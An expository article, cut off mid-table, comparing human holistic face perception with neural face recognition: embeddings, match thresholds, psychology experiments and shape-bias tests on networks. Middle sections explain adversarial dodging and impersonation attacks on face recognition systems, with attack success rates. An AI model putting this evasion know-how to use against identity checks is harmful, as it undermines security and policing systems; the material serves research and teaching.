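# Human and machine face recognition: how they differ and what this means for adversarial attacks

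## How people and software tell one face from another

Face recognition means identifying someone from their face, or deciding whether two images show the same person. People do it with relatives, colleagues and actors, usually without effort. Software does it to unlock a phone, check a traveller against a passport photograph or search a police collection for a suspect. The software is very accurate on good photographs. The US National Academies' *Facial Recognition Technology* (2024) reports a 99.9 per cent success rate for the leading 2023 algorithms when they search mugshots of 12 million people for a match. Accuracy falls sharply when the picture is poor or the subject does not cooperate.

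The same software has a weakness with no obvious counterpart in people. Someone can deliberately alter an image, often too slightly for a person to notice, and make the software miss a true match or report a false one. One common suggestion is that this weakness arises because people perceive a face as a whole, while software uses whatever details happen to separate one identity from another. Judging this suggestion requires some idea of what psychologists mean by "a whole" and what the software computes.

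### Wholes, spacings and parts

Featural information is the shape, colour and texture of single parts of a face, such as an eye or the mouth. Configural information is the spatial relations between those parts. Piepers and Robbins (2012), in *A Review and Clarification of the Terms “holistic,” “configural,” and “relational”*, follow earlier work in dividing it into two kinds. The first-order configuration is the layout that all faces share, with the eyes above the nose and the nose above the mouth, and it helps a viewer recognise that something is a face. The second-order configuration is the exact spacing, such as the distance between the eyes, which varies from person to person and so helps to tell people apart. Most authors who write "configural" without qualification mean this spacing. Holistic processing is perceiving a face as an integrated whole, so that one part changes how another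 part looks. Unlike the other two terms, it refers to something the viewer does rather than something in the image. Piepers and Robbins compare the resulting whole to the area of a square, which none of the four sides has on its own.

Psychologists broadly agree that people process faces more holistically than other objects, but they disagree about what the whole contains. The strictest view is that people store each face as a template that isn't divided into parts. Piepers and Robbins doubt this, because people would then need a separate template of every acquaintance for each viewpoint, expression and hairstyle. They prefer a model in which holistic and part-based processing run in parallel. Some who accept that model think the whole includes only the spacing of the parts, while others think it also includes their shapes. *Second-order facial features are processed analytically in composite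 faces* describes both the template view and a rival definition, which treats holism as a habit of attention that people acquire through long experience with faces and cannot switch off. In *Meanings, Mechanisms, and Measures of Holistic Processing*, Richler, Palmeri and Gauthier (2012) warn that researchers use "holistic processing" for both a theory and a measured effect, which need not correspond. Saying that a machine "lacks holistic processing" therefore means little without specifying the test.

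### From photograph to score

The first face recognition software, developed by Woodrow Bledsoe and his colleagues in the mid-1960s, compared 20 distances, such as the width of the mouth. These were derived from landmarks that a person marked by hand on each photograph. From the late 1980s, other researchers used the whole image instead, compressing its pixels into a shorter list of values with a statistical method called principal component analysis. Engineers also call such methods holistic, as in Kilany and Mahfouz (2025), *A comprehensive survey of deep face verification systems adversarial attacks*, but they mean only that the calculation uses every pixel. The term applies whether or not one part of the face alters how the system represents another.

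Over the past decade, developers have largely switched to deep convolutional neural networks. These networks pass the image through many layers of weighted sums, with a simple non-linear step after each, and training sets the weights. The National Academies trace the change to 2014, when researchers at Facebook trained a network on 800 to 1,200 photographs of each of 4,030 people.

A modern system first detects the face in the photograph. An alignment step then locates a few landmarks and rotates, scales and crops the picture so that the eyes, nose and mouth fall in roughly the same places every time. *ArcFace* (Deng, Guo and colleagues, 2018), whose training method became a baseline for the field, uses five landmarks and a crop of 112 by 112 pixels. Kilany and Mahfouz cite a rise in accuracy from 98.87 to 99.63 per cent when the developers of FaceNet, an earlier network, added alignment.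 The National Academies point out that hair and skin pores disappear at the resolution of the *ArcFace* crop, and that the scars and moles a human examiner can use to tell identical twins apart often disappear too. If the software picks up something that people miss, it is therefore unlikely to be fine detail of this sort.

The network turns the crop into an embedding, a list of numbers that stands for the face (the industry often says "template"). In ArcFace the list has 512 entries. One can picture it as an arrow in a space of 512 dimensions, and once the system has scaled all arrows to the same length, only their directions differ. To compare two faces with embeddings *a* and *b*, the system can take the cosine of the angle between them:

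$$\cos(a,b)=\frac{a\cdot b}{\|a\|\,\|b\|}$$

The value is 1 for arrows that point the same way, 0 for arrows at right angles and −1 for arrows that point in opposite directions. If the value is above a chosen match threshold, the software classifies the two images as showing the same person.

A cosine of 0.60 is a similarity score, not a 60 per cent chance of a match. Every developer has its own scale, so scores from different products are not comparable, and anyone who uses a threshold has to calibrate it for each model. *Wrong Input, Wrong Threshold* (2026), which re-examines image changes meant to shield people from face recognition, sets a separate threshold for each model and each way of preparing the crop, so that 1 per cent of comparisons between different people pass. On its four standard networks, the scores for different people have a standard deviation of about 0.11.

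### Two tasks and two errors

The Congressional Research Service's *Facial Recognition Technology* (2026) distinguishes two uses of such a score. In verification, or one-to-one matching, the system compares a new image with one known face, as when a phone checks its owner's face. In identification, or one-to-many matching, it searches a database for faces that resemble the new image. Either use can produce a false match, where the software declares two different people to be the same, or a false non-match, where it fails to connect two images of one person. Raising the threshold reduces false matches but increases false non-matches, so NIST, the US standards institute that tests these algorithms, treats the threshold as a policy choice for the system's owner. A low score doesn't always mean that the images show different people, because a blurred photograph of the right person can score as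 low as a sharp photograph of a stranger.

A search is more likely to produce a false match when the database is larger. Suppose that one comparison between strangers in 10,000 produces a false match. For a phone, this is a small risk. But a search through 10,000 strangers has about a 63 per cent chance of producing at least one false match, if the comparisons are independent (1 − (1 − 0.0001)^10,000). Operators therefore limit what a search returns. An October 2025 report by Britain's National Physical Laboratory describes two settings for this, the number of top matches to return and a threshold that each match has to exceed. Criminal investigations usually don't use the threshold. According to the National Academies, their searches always return a ranked list of candidates, whether or not the database contains the person, and an official reviews the list. Someone who wants to evade such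 a search has to stay off the list or get past the reviewer.

### What training rewards

Where the embeddings lie depends on training. Deng and colleagues train on photographs with identity labels, in one collection 5.8 million images of about 85,000 people. During training the network carries an extra final layer, which stores one direction for every identity, roughly the centre of that person's images. Let θ_j be the angle between the embedding of an image and the direction for identity *j*, and let *y* be the true identity. For one image the loss, the quantity that training drives down, is

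$$L=-\log\frac{e^{s\cos(\theta_y+m)}}{e^{s\cos(\theta_y+m)}+\sum_{j\neq y}e^{s\cos\theta_j}}$$

The fraction approaches 1, and the loss approaches 0, when the image lies close to its own centre and far from all the others. The scale *s*, which ArcFace sets to 64, magnifies the difference between near and far centres. To make the task harder, the calculation adds a margin *m* of 0.5 radians, about 29 degrees, to the angle between the image and its own centre.

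For example, suppose an image lies 30 degrees from its own centre, which is about where the angles end up in ArcFace training, and a single rival identity lies at 60 degrees. Without the margin, the loss would be less than one ten-billionth, leaving training almost nothing to correct. With the margin, the image counts as lying at 58.6 degrees, barely closer than the rival, and the loss is 0.24. Training therefore keeps pulling images of the same person together and pushing different people apart, well after a plain classifier would already have the right answer.

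The loss formula rewards the network for separating identities by any property of the crop that works, which researchers call a discriminative feature. It contains no term for eyes, the distance between them or the face as a whole. A feature is useful only if it holds across each person's training photographs, which differ in pose, light, expression and age. Within that limit, the loss neither favours nor discourages the cues that people use, so a network might well arrive at something like holistic processing simply because it separates people well. After training, the developers discard the final layer and keep the part that makes embeddings, which then has to separate people who were absent from the training set.

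### Adversarial examples

The variation in ordinary training photographs comes about by accident. An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed on purpose so that a model errs, usually while people still judge it correctly. Write *x* for the image, *y* for the correct answer, *f* for the model and *L* for its loss. The attacker looks for the change δ that solves

$$\max_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon} L\big(f(x+\delta),\,y\big)$$

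The norm ‖δ‖ measures the size of the change, and ε, the perturbation budget, caps it. A common choice of norm is the largest change to any single pixel value. On the usual scale from 0 to 255, a budget of 8 then lets every value change by up to 8. The budget is only a rough substitute for requiring that people notice nothing, since a change that is obvious on smooth skin may be invisible in hair. Attacks on a physical camera often have other limits. For example, an attacker might alter the colours freely, but only on the frame of a pair of glasses. Specialists call it a presentation attack when the attacker shows the camera an artefact, such as a mask or a printed face.

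An attacker who knows the model can search for δ by computing how the loss responds to each pixel and adjusting the pixels to raise it. Training uses the same kind of calculation to adjust the model's weights and lower the loss. Projected gradient descent, one of the standard methods in NIST's (2025) taxonomy of attacks, repeats the attacker's adjustment in small steps and brings the image back within the budget after each one.

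A white-box attack assumes that the attacker has full knowledge of the model, which is a strong assumption but lets evaluators test the worst case. In a black-box attack, the attacker knows little or nothing about the model and can at most submit images and read the answers. An adversarial example transfers when it fools a model other than the one it was made for, so an outsider can build the example on a substitute network and then try it on the real one. To defend a model through adversarial training, developers generate adversarial examples during training and teach the model their correct labels.

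The change also has to survive the earlier stages of the system. *Wrong Input, Wrong Threshold* notes that a deployed system runs its detector on the photograph it receives, altered or not. Cropping and resizing may then shift or blur a pattern that the attacker computed for an image already cropped and resized.

### Dodging and impersonation in numbers

An attacker on a face recognition system tries to change the similarity score, either to avoid a match with himself (dodging) or to obtain a match with a chosen other person (impersonation). Suppose, for illustration, that the threshold is 0.30, that two ordinary photographs of the same person score 0.60, and that a stranger scores 0.05 against the person he wants to pass for. Dodging then requires lowering the score from 0.60 to below 0.30, and impersonation requires raising it from 0.05 to above 0.30. A threshold of 0.30 is plausible here,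 because if strangers' scores followed a bell curve around 0.05 with the standard deviation of 0.11 mentioned above, a little over 1 per cent of them would pass it by chance.

The dodger has to move the embedding by about 19 degrees and the impersonator by only about 15, but dodging is easier because many more directions lead away from the person's own region of the space than toward the target's. Suppose a change to the image sent the embedding in a random direction. In 512 dimensions, two random directions are nearly always close to a right angle, with a cosine that typically differs from zero by only about 0.04. The changed image would almost certainly fall below 0.30 against the person's own photograph, so the dodge would succeed. Its chance of rising above 0.30 against one particular target would be far less than one in a billion. Real faces cluster more than random directions do, which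 improves the impersonator's odds, but dodging is still easier.

Kilany and Mahfouz likewise call targeted attacks, which aim at one particular wrong answer, more complicated than untargeted ones. The gap in difficulty should be smallest for a white-box attacker, who can compute the best direction for either kind of attack. It should widen when the attacker relies on transfer, because a direction computed on a substitute network will be somewhat wrong for the real one, and that error is less likely to ruin an untargeted attack.

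An attack can impersonate someone without evading recognition, or evade recognition without impersonating anyone. *AI Evasion and Impersonation Attacks on Facial Re-Identification with Activation Map Explanations* (2026) tested a printed-style patch of adversarial pixels on FaceNet. The patch raised the similarity to the target from 18 to 48 per cent, but lowered the similarity to the original person only from 75 to 69 per cent. An image can therefore become more similar to another person and still match the original one. This is consistent with the criticism in *Controllable Adversarial Makeup for Privacy via Text-Guided Diffusion* (2025) that methods built for impersonation give weak protection to people who only want to avoid recognition.

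Raising the threshold makes impersonation harder and dodging easier. On the same bell-curve assumption, an owner who wanted only one stranger in 10,000 to pass would have to raise it to about 0.46. The impersonator would then need a gain of 0.41 instead of 0.25, but the dodger would need a drop of only 0.14 instead of 0.30. An attack's success rate therefore means little unless the threshold is also given. Even a strict threshold does not always prevent impersonation. In *Breaking High Confidence* (2026), where the attacks use reconstructed faces rather than slightly altered photographs, a baseline method succeeded in at most 0.60 per cent of attempts at a strict threshold, while the most developed version succeeded in more than 92 per cent.

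### Does the difference in processing explain the weakness?

The idea that holistic perception protects people from adversarial attacks, and that software is vulnerable without it, combines four claims. The first is that people rely on the whole face in a way that small changes to the image do not disturb. The second is that networks rely on something else, and the third is that attacks work by exploiting it. The fourth is that a network that processed faces more as people do would be harder to fool. Researchers can test each claim separately, and support for one is not support for the next.

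Networks trained on faces show several of the signs that psychologists use to identify holistic processing in people, so the supposed difference may be smaller than it sounds. The comparison is also uneven, because an attacker can compute how a network responds to every pixel but can't do the same for a human viewer. The final claim could fail even if all the others held, because a network might combine the parts of a face much as people do and still be fooled by a small change in the pixels that no person would notice.

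## Experiments on how people recognise faces

Psychologists can't directly observe how someone's visual system represents a face, so they alter pictures of faces and record the mistakes people make. The main evidence for holistic perception is that changing the mouth in a picture also changes how the eyes look. In the earliest classic experiment, which was less direct, psychologists only turned the faces upside down.

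### Upside-down faces

Yin (1969), in *Looking at Upside-Down Faces*, showed 26 volunteers a series of pictures for three seconds each. He then showed them pairs, each containing one picture from the series and one new picture, and asked which they had seen before. The pictures were of faces, houses, aeroplanes and stick figures in motion, all of which people normally see one way up. Each volunteer did the task once with everything upright and once with everything upside down. The average number of errors in 12 pairs, where guessing would give six, was as follows:

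| Pictures | Upright | Upside down |
|---|---|---|
| Faces | 0.89 | 4.35 |
| Houses | 2.23 | 3.42 |
| Aeroplanes | 3.65 | 3.85 |
| Stick figures | 2.35 | 3.27 |

Faces went from the easiest material to the hardest. Yin realised that performance on faces might have fallen the most only because it started highest, so he ran another experiment in which faces were not the easiest material. It compared line drawings of faces with drawings of faceless figures in period costume. Errors in nine pairs rose from 1.35 to 2.69 for the faces and from 0.48 to 0.78 for the costumes. The increase was again larger for faces, but the comparison is rough because the volunteers made so few errors on the costumes.

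When asked how they had remembered the pictures, the volunteers said they looked for a distinguishing feature in most of the material, but mostly tried to form a general impression of faces. None of them could form such an impression of an upside-down face. These reports are suggestive, but the error scores alone are not enough to identify what inversion disrupts, because it turns every part of the face and every relation between parts at once.

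In *Why Faces Are and Are Not Special*, Diamond and Carey (1986) showed that inversion can also harm recognition of material other than faces, and they explained the effect by expertise. Their tests with landscapes showed that differences in how elements are arranged are not enough to guarantee a large inversion effect. In *The composite effect reveals that human (but not other primate) faces are special to humans*, Sulikowski, Favelle and colleagues (2023) found that inversion disrupted the matching of chimpanzee and marmoset faces about as much as that of human faces, but had no reliable effect on cat faces or apples.

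### Two people in one face

In *Configurational Information in Face Perception* (2013, reprinted from 1987), Young, Hellawell and Hay joined the top half of one well-known face to the bottom half of another. The halves seemed to form a new, unfamiliar face, and people found it harder to identify either half. The difficulty disappeared when the composite was upside down. It also arose with faces that participants had seen only as fragments, so it does not depend on already knowing the whole face.

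Most later experiments use unfamiliar faces and ask participants to compare them instead of naming them. In one version, run by McKone, Aimola Davies and colleagues (2013) in *Importance of the Inverted Control in Measuring Holistic Face Processing*, participants see two faces in turn, each for 300 milliseconds, and say whether the top halves are the same, ignoring the bottom halves. In one trial, the first face has the top half of man A and the bottom half of man B, and the second has the same picture of A's top half with the bottom half of man C. The right answer is "same", but people often get it wrong because the new bottom half makes the top half look different. They make fewer mistakes on trials where the bottom half is shifted sideways so that the two halves no longer form a face.

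The composite effect is the difference in accuracy on these "same" trials:

$$\text{composite effect}=\text{accuracy}_{\text{misaligned}}-\text{accuracy}_{\text{aligned}}$$

McKone and colleagues measured a difference of 15.5 percentage points for upright faces and 2.8 for inverted ones. The shifted version has the same parts and the same correct answer, so neither difficult faces nor poor memory for them can explain the difference.

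However, attention might explain the composite effect. Someone who can't confine their attention to the top half of a face will take in more of the bottom half when it is directly underneath than when it is off to one side. This would produce a composite effect even if they saw the face as a collection of parts. McKone and colleagues therefore insist on testing inverted faces in every study. Inversion removes the illusion but keeps the pictures, instructions and demands on attention the same, so any effect that remains must have another cause.

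Their results show that the precaution is necessary. When participants had to judge the bottom half, the effect was as large for inverted faces as for upright ones, presumably because the eyes in the other half drew their attention. In a version that timed how quickly people named the top half, aligning the halves slowed East Asian participants by 72 milliseconds with upright faces and 49 with inverted ones, but the difference between the two was not reliable. Neither the participants' culture or sex nor the way the halves were joined predicted when such false effects would appear. In one experiment with male faces, men showed a larger upright effect than women, but the same gap appeared with inverted faces, so the result does not show that men process male faces more holistically.

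The control assumes that people never perceive inverted faces holistically. McKone and colleagues defend this assumption by pointing out that nobody reports seeing the illusions in inverted faces, however long they look. One study did find holistic processing of inverted faces after 800 milliseconds of viewing, but they reject it because it inferred holistic processing from conflicting answers rather than from a change in how the face looked.

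### Partial and complete designs

The trial described above belongs to what researchers call the partial design, in which the bottom halves always differ. The complete design also includes trials on which they match:

| Top halves | Bottom halves | Right answer | Trial type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same | Same | "Same" | Congruent |
| Same | Different | "Same" | Incongruent |
| Different | Different | "Different" | Congruent |
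| Different | Same | "Different" | Incongruent |

On congruent trials, the response implied by the irrelevant halves matches the correct answer, and on incongruent trials it conflicts with it. Researchers measure holistic processing by how much better people do on congruent trials than on incongruent ones, and they usually check that misaligning the halves reduces this advantage.

The reason for the extra trials is response bias. Suppose that, with aligned halves, a participant answers "same" on 70 per cent of the trials where the tops are the same and on 10 per cent of those where they differ. With misaligned halves, the figures are 85 and 22 per cent. The partial design gives a composite effect of 15 points. Signal detection theory separates the ability to tell two things apart from the readiness to give one answer. It measures the ability as

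$$d'=z(\text{hits})-z(\text{false alarms})$$

where *z* converts a proportion into a position on a bell curve. For this participant *d′* is 1.81 in both conditions. He tells the top halves apart equally well either way, and has merely become readier to answer "same" when the halves are misaligned. *Measuring the Contributions of Perceptual and Attentional Processes* cites Richler and Gauthier's recommendation of the complete design for this reason, and warns that the two designs can lead to opposite conclusions.

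Bruno Rossion, the main defender of the partial design, argues that only the "same" trials are informative, because holistic perception makes no clear prediction for "different" trials. *On Response Bias in the Face Congruency Effect* replies that aligned and misaligned faces look visibly different, so participants may adopt a different response bias for each. But if a new bottom half makes the top half look different, people will answer "different" more often whether or not the tops match, and the calculation of *d′* can't distinguish this illusion from response bias.

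Testing inverted faces also helps to detect response bias, which should persist when the faces are upside down. It also exposes a weakness in the complete design. *Looking at the upper facial half enlarges the range* cites evidence that this design produces similar effects for upright and inverted faces, and even for other objects, and treats it as a measure of attentional interference. That study used the partial design, then replicated its main result with a task in which participants chose between two alternatives, which rules out a bias toward "same" or "different". *Influence of Perceptual Discriminability and Spatial Distance on Holistic Processing of Faces* keeps the complete design but uses inverted faces as the baseline, because line patterns can also produce the effect. The most trustworthy evidence for holistic perception is therefore an effect that is much larger for upright faces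 than for inverted ones, in a task that also rules out response bias.

### A nose in its own face

Tanaka and Farah (1993), in *Parts and Wholes in Face Recognition*, tested how people remember faces. Twenty students learned the names of six men's faces, assembled from a small stock of eyes, noses and mouths. In some trials, the students then saw two isolated parts, such as two noses, and had to say which was Larry's. In others, they saw two whole faces that differed only in that part, and had to say which was Larry. They chose correctly in 73 per cent of trials with whole faces and 62 per cent with isolated parts, even though the rest of the face could not help them tell the two pictures apart.

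Participants also learned scrambled faces, with the features in the wrong places, and the advantage of seeing a part within the face disappeared. Accuracy was 71 per cent for isolated parts and 64 per cent for the same parts in the scrambled face. Further experiments found no such advantage for houses or inverted faces either. Behrmann, Richler and colleagues (2015) report the accuracy in the comparison with houses as 65 per cent for isolated face parts and 77 per cent for parts within the face. For houses, it was 81 per cent for isolated parts and 79 per cent for parts within the house.

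The part-whole effect could instead arise because people remember better when the test resembles what they learned, as it does when they study and are tested on whole faces. The results for scrambled faces count against this, since the students also saw those at the test just as they had learned them. Still, McKone and colleagues found a part-whole effect for inverted faces in one set-up, which they attribute to this feature of memory, so this task also needs an inverted control.

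### The Thatcher illusion

The last of the four classic demonstrations, *Margaret Thatcher* (Thompson, 1980), used a photograph of the British prime minister. A face whose eyes and mouth have been flipped in place looks grotesque upright, but almost normal when the whole picture is turned upside down. According to McKone and colleagues, people who know the trick can often spot the alteration in the inverted picture, but it still does not look grotesque to them.

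*Revisiting the Perception of Upside-Down Faces* describes an attempt to find the angle at which people's perception of a rotated face changes. Participants rated faces from 1 (normal) to 7 (bizarre) at angles between upright and upside down. For ordinary faces, and for faces with whitened eyes and blackened teeth, the ratings rose steadily with the angle. For faces with altered spatial relations, including flipped eyes and mouths, there was a break in the ratings between 90 and 120 degrees. This suggests that at some point as a face turns, people stop processing it the way they process an upright face, rather than just finding it gradually harder. The ratings measure how a face looks, so they do not show that the same process is responsible for recognising who someone is.

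### One ability or several?

People who show one of the four effects strongly do not always show the others strongly, as they should if the effects had a single cause. Sulikowski and colleagues cite work by Rezlescu and others, who found that the inversion and part-whole effects were moderately correlated, that the composite effect was correlated with neither, and that only the inversion effect reliably predicted how well someone recognised faces. Sulikowski and colleagues also found that the faces of other primates produced an inversion effect but no convincing composite effect. The correlations may be low partly because each score is a difference between two noisy measurements. Even so, a person or a neural network that shows one of these effects need not show the others.

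Researchers also disagree about what "holistic" means. Tanaka and Farah meant the undivided template, though they allowed that this might be a matter of degree. McKone and colleagues count both shapes and distances as part of the whole, and reject the idea that holistic perception is just a broad spread of attention. People with prosopagnosia, who can't recognise faces, show impaired holistic perception but respond normally to a large letter made of small letters, a standard test of attention to overall shape. The Himba of northern Namibia tend strongly to see the small letters first, yet they respond normally to Thatcher-style faces. Behrmann and colleagues, like Piepers and Robbins, doubt that the mechanism is a single template of the whole face.

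### Large templates in a simulated visual system

Tan and Poggio (2016), in *Neural Tuning Size in a Model of Primate Visual Processing*, used a simulation to show that no such template is needed. The early layers of their model detect edges at different orientations, as cells early in the visual system do. The next layer holds 1,000 templates, each a stored pattern of edge responses to a patch of a training face. For a new face, the model records how strongly each template matches at the position where it fits best. It then compares two faces by the distance between their lists of 1,000 responses, much as face recognition software compares embeddings.

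Tan and Poggio changed only the size of the templates. The large ones covered about 39 per cent of a face, enough for several features, while the small ones covered about 4 per cent, roughly an eye or a nose. With large templates the model produced the composite, inversion and part-whole effects. With small ones the composite effect disappeared and the other two shrank, even though the small templates together covered the face about 43 times over. The full effects therefore required single units that responded to combinations of parts, so that a change in one part altered the response to its neighbours. All the templates used the same fairly coarse level of detail, so differences in detail cannot explain the result.

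The simulation shows that this mechanism can produce the effects, but not that the brain uses it. Recordings from macaques offer some support, because cells in two of the areas that respond to faces were tuned to at most four of seven face parts. But Tan and Poggio predict that different measures of holism should correlate with each other, which fits poorly with Rezlescu's results. Large templates would not obviously protect against adversarial examples either, since a template that adds up responses across half a face can also add up many small changes spread over that half.

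### When one feature is enough

These experiments do not rule out that people can also recognise faces by their individual features. Yin's volunteers looked for distinguishing features in most of his other pictures, and people still recognise inverted faces better than chance. Professional examiners systematically compare faces feature by feature.

Hahn, Phillips and colleagues (2026), in *Facial feature prioritization by forensic specialists*, tested how little of a face forensic specialists need to see to identify it. They recruited 27 staff of US federal agencies who reported training or experience in comparing faces. On each of 24 trials, the specialist saw uncovered pictures of two different people and had to say which of them was in a third picture, which started completely covered. The specialist could uncover nine regions of the third picture one at a time: cheeks, chin, ears, eyes,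 eyebrows, forehead, neck, nose and mouth. A correct answer earned 100 points and a wrong one lost 200. Uncovering the first region did not affect the score, but each further region lost 30 points. Some specialists chose the regions themselves, while others had to follow a fixed order.

Participants who chose for themselves decided after one region in 76 per cent of trials and after two in another 17 per cent. Nautilus, a science magazine, put accuracy after one or two regions at 90 per cent. The paper's own estimates for different conditions and numbers of regions are mostly between 92 and 98 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Participants chose ears most often, and specialists who saw only ears were 93 per cent accurate. Specialists who saw only the forehead were 94 per cent accurate, but they uncovered it so seldom that the true figure could be as low as 71 per cent. Noses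 were less reliable.

The scoring rewarded specialists for stopping early, so the results show what they can do rather than how they normally work. They also saw both candidates in full, so they could look for a region where the two differed before uncovering anything. When the regions came in a fixed order, starting with those where the candidates looked most alike, specialists decided after one region in only 35 per cent of trials. Accuracy did not rise with the number of regions uncovered, and Hahn and colleagues suggest that specialists may rely on the latest region instead of combining them all. But people uncover more regions when a case is difficult, and that alone could keep accuracy flat. The study had no comparison group of untrained people.

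Ordinary people can also make some use of single features. Hahn and colleagues cite experiments in which directing untrained participants to informative features improved their accuracy, though in one experiment it also led to more false matches, and in another the participants couldn't identify those features on their own afterwards. It is well established that people integrate the parts of an upright face even when told to ignore some of them. They can also recognise someone from a single feature when the task requires it, and training probably helps.

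### Familiar and unfamiliar faces

People match photographs of someone they know more accurately than photographs of a stranger. In *Masked face matching benefits from isolated facial features*, Zhang, Sauerland and colleagues (2025) describe verifying a stranger's identity as difficult even without a mask. Their participants did better when both pictures showed a similar amount of the face (two full faces, or a masked face and an isolated feature) than when only one showed the full face.

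Strangers are hard to match because one person can look very different from one photograph to the next. Hahn and colleagues used photographs from a test in which ordinary participants saw three pictures, two of the same person, and had to pick the odd one out. In the hardest sets, two different people often looked more alike than the two pictures of one person. Someone who knows a face can allow for this variation because they have seen it in different lighting and with different expressions. A border official comparing a traveller with a passport photograph can't, which also makes it harder to notice a photograph blended from two people.

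Holistic perception doesn't remove this difficulty. Hole (1994), in *Configurational factors in the perception of unfamiliar faces*, found the composite effect with strangers' faces too, so people integrate the parts of these faces even though they match the faces poorly. In the research that Sulikowski and colleagues review, the size of a person's composite effect is at most weakly related to how well they recognise faces.

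## The same tests run on neural networks

Psychologists' tests of perception need only pictures and answers, so researchers can run many of them on neural networks too. The belief that machines depend on local detail comes mainly from tests of object networks, which sort photographs into categories such as cats and cars. Most of these networks are trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. A face network instead receives only pictures of faces and has to tell one person from another. Several tests give different results for the two kinds of network.

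### Texture against shape

A photograph of a cat shows both the cat's shape and the texture of its fur, so a correct answer doesn't reveal which of them a network used. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues, 2018) therefore used 1,280 pictures in which shape and texture indicate different categories, such as a cat with the skin of an elephant. The researchers made them with style transfer, which repaints one image in the texture of another. Human participants saw each picture for 300 milliseconds, followed by visual noise, and then chose one of 16 categories. They were told that there was no right or wrong answer. Four networks trained on ImageNet classified the same pictures.

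The shape bias is the share of decisions that follow shape. Answers that match neither cue do not count:

$$\text{shape bias}=\frac{\text{answers matching the shape}}{\text{answers matching the shape}+\text{answers matching the texture}}$$

People had a shape bias of 95.9 per cent. The figure was 42.9 per cent for AlexNet, 31.2 for GoogLeNet, 22.1 for ResNet-50 and 17.2 for VGG-16, all standard network designs from 2012 to 2015. All four networks had correctly classified the original objects and textures, so they could recognise each cue on its own.

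This preference depends heavily on the training pictures. Geirhos and colleagues repainted all of ImageNet in the styles of randomly chosen paintings, so that texture no longer indicated the category. A new ResNet-50 trained on these images had a shape bias of 81 per cent. The same architecture can therefore learn to follow shape when texture is useless, but training on ordinary photographs does little to encourage this.

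### Recognising objects from small patches

A network can classify most ImageNet images without using the shape of the whole object. Brendel and Bethge (2019), in *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet*, built a variant of ResNet-50 called BagNet, which processes an image only in small squares. It calculates the evidence for every category in each square, then averages the evidence over all squares, ignoring where each one lies. With squares of 33 by 33 pixels, about 2 per cent of the image, the right category was among BagNet's top five in 87.6 per cent of cases. With squares of 17 by 17 pixels, this fell to 80.5 per cent, about as good as AlexNet. An ordinary ResNet-50, which can combine information from the whole image, reached 92.9 per cent in tests by Geirhos and colleagues.

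Some of the patches that most influenced BagNets' classifications have little to do with the object itself. BagNets used fingers against a greenish background as evidence for a tench, a large fish, because anglers often hold up their catch for photos.

BagNet can't process an image holistically, because the evidence from one square never depends on what is in another. Brendel and Bethge give the example of five unconnected wheels, which would count as stronger evidence for a bicycle than a photograph of an actual bicycle. Let ℓ be the evidence for a category, and let δ₁, δ₂ and so on be changes to well-separated parts of an image *x*. For BagNet, the effect of making all the changes together is exactly the sum of their separate effects:

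$$\ell(x)-\ell\Big(x+\sum_i\delta_i\Big)=\sum_i\big(\ell(x)-\ell(x+\delta_i)\big)$$

Brendel and Bethge tested ordinary object networks by blanking out patches of an image one at a time and then all at once. If the separate effects don't add up to the combined effect, one part of the image affects how the network processes another, which is close to what psychologists mean by holistic processing. In VGG-16, parts more than 30 pixels apart hardly interacted. Interactions were stronger in deeper and more accurate networks.

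When an algorithm scrambled pictures into textures, VGG-16's accuracy fell only from 90.1 to 79.4 per cent, although the scrambling made the task much harder for people. This result may apply only to VGG-16, since the scrambling algorithm doesn't work for ResNets and other later designs.

### Why shape bias is only a relative measure

A network's shape bias can rise without the network getting any better at recognising shapes. Suppose a network classifies 100 conflicting pictures, and 20 of its answers match the shape, 60 match the texture and 20 match neither. Its shape bias is 20 out of 80, or 25 per cent. Now suppose a change in training almost stops it using texture, so that 20 answers still match the shape, but only 5 match the texture and 75 match neither. Its shape bias is now 20 out of 25, or 80 per cent.

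Doshi, Konkle and colleagues (2025), in *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models*, found signs that something like this happens in practice. When they removed the conflicting texture from the background of the pictures and left the object unchanged, the shape bias of a wide range of networks rose substantially, about as much as it does after training on repainted photographs. They also traced which parts of the image drove the decisions of a ResNet-50 trained on such photographs, and often found small, richly textured fragments instead of the whole object.

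The measure also assumes that shape and texture compete, but a good visual system could use both. Testing whether a network is sensitive to the arrangement of parts requires pictures with the same parts in different arrangements.

### Two animals from the same sixteen pieces

Doshi and colleagues made such pictures with a diffusion model, an image generator that starts from random noise and removes a little of it at each step, guided by a text description. Each picture is a painting made of 16 square pieces that form one animal in one order and a different animal in another. At each step, the generator estimates what noise to remove to make the picture look more like, for example, a wolf. It then rearranges the squares into the other order and estimates what noise to remove to make this version look more like an elephant. Finally, it puts the second estimate back into the original order,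 adds it to the first, and removes noise based on the sum.

The test set contains 72 pairs of pictures and nine kinds of animal. The Configural Shape Score is the share of pairs in which a model recognises both images. If *x*⁽¹⁾ and *x*⁽²⁾ are the two images in a pair, *y*⁽¹⁾ and *y*⁽²⁾ the right answers and *f* the model, then

$$\text{CSS}(f)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\Big[f(x_i^{(1)})=y_i^{(1)}\ \text{and}\ f(x_i^{(2)})=y_i^{(2)}\Big]$$

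where the bracket counts 1 if both answers are right and 0 otherwise, and *N* is 72. Someone who guesses has a chance of 1/9 for each image and therefore 1/81, or about 1.2 per cent, for the pair. A model that took no account of the arrangement would do even worse than guessing. It would give the same answer to both images, and one of those answers must be wrong. Making a model less sensitive to texture cannot raise the score by itself.

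Doshi and colleagues tested 86 trained models, including several vision transformers. A vision transformer divides the image into patches and, through a mechanism called attention, lets the representation of each patch draw on those of all the others. The results below are for models whose accuracy on ImageNet they also report:

| Model | What it learned from | ImageNet accuracy (%) | Configural Shape Score (%) |
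|---|---|---|---|
| BagNet, 9-pixel squares | Category labels | 41.38 | 2.78 |
| BagNet, 17-pixel squares | Category labels | 55.08 | 1.38 |
| BagNet, 33-pixel squares | Category labels | 61.28 | 5.5 |
| ViT-B/16 | Category labels | 76.35 | 23.61 |
| SigLIP ViT-B/16 | Images paired with text | 74.96 | 77.78 |
| DINOv2-B/14 | Images without labels | 84.1 | 61.11 |

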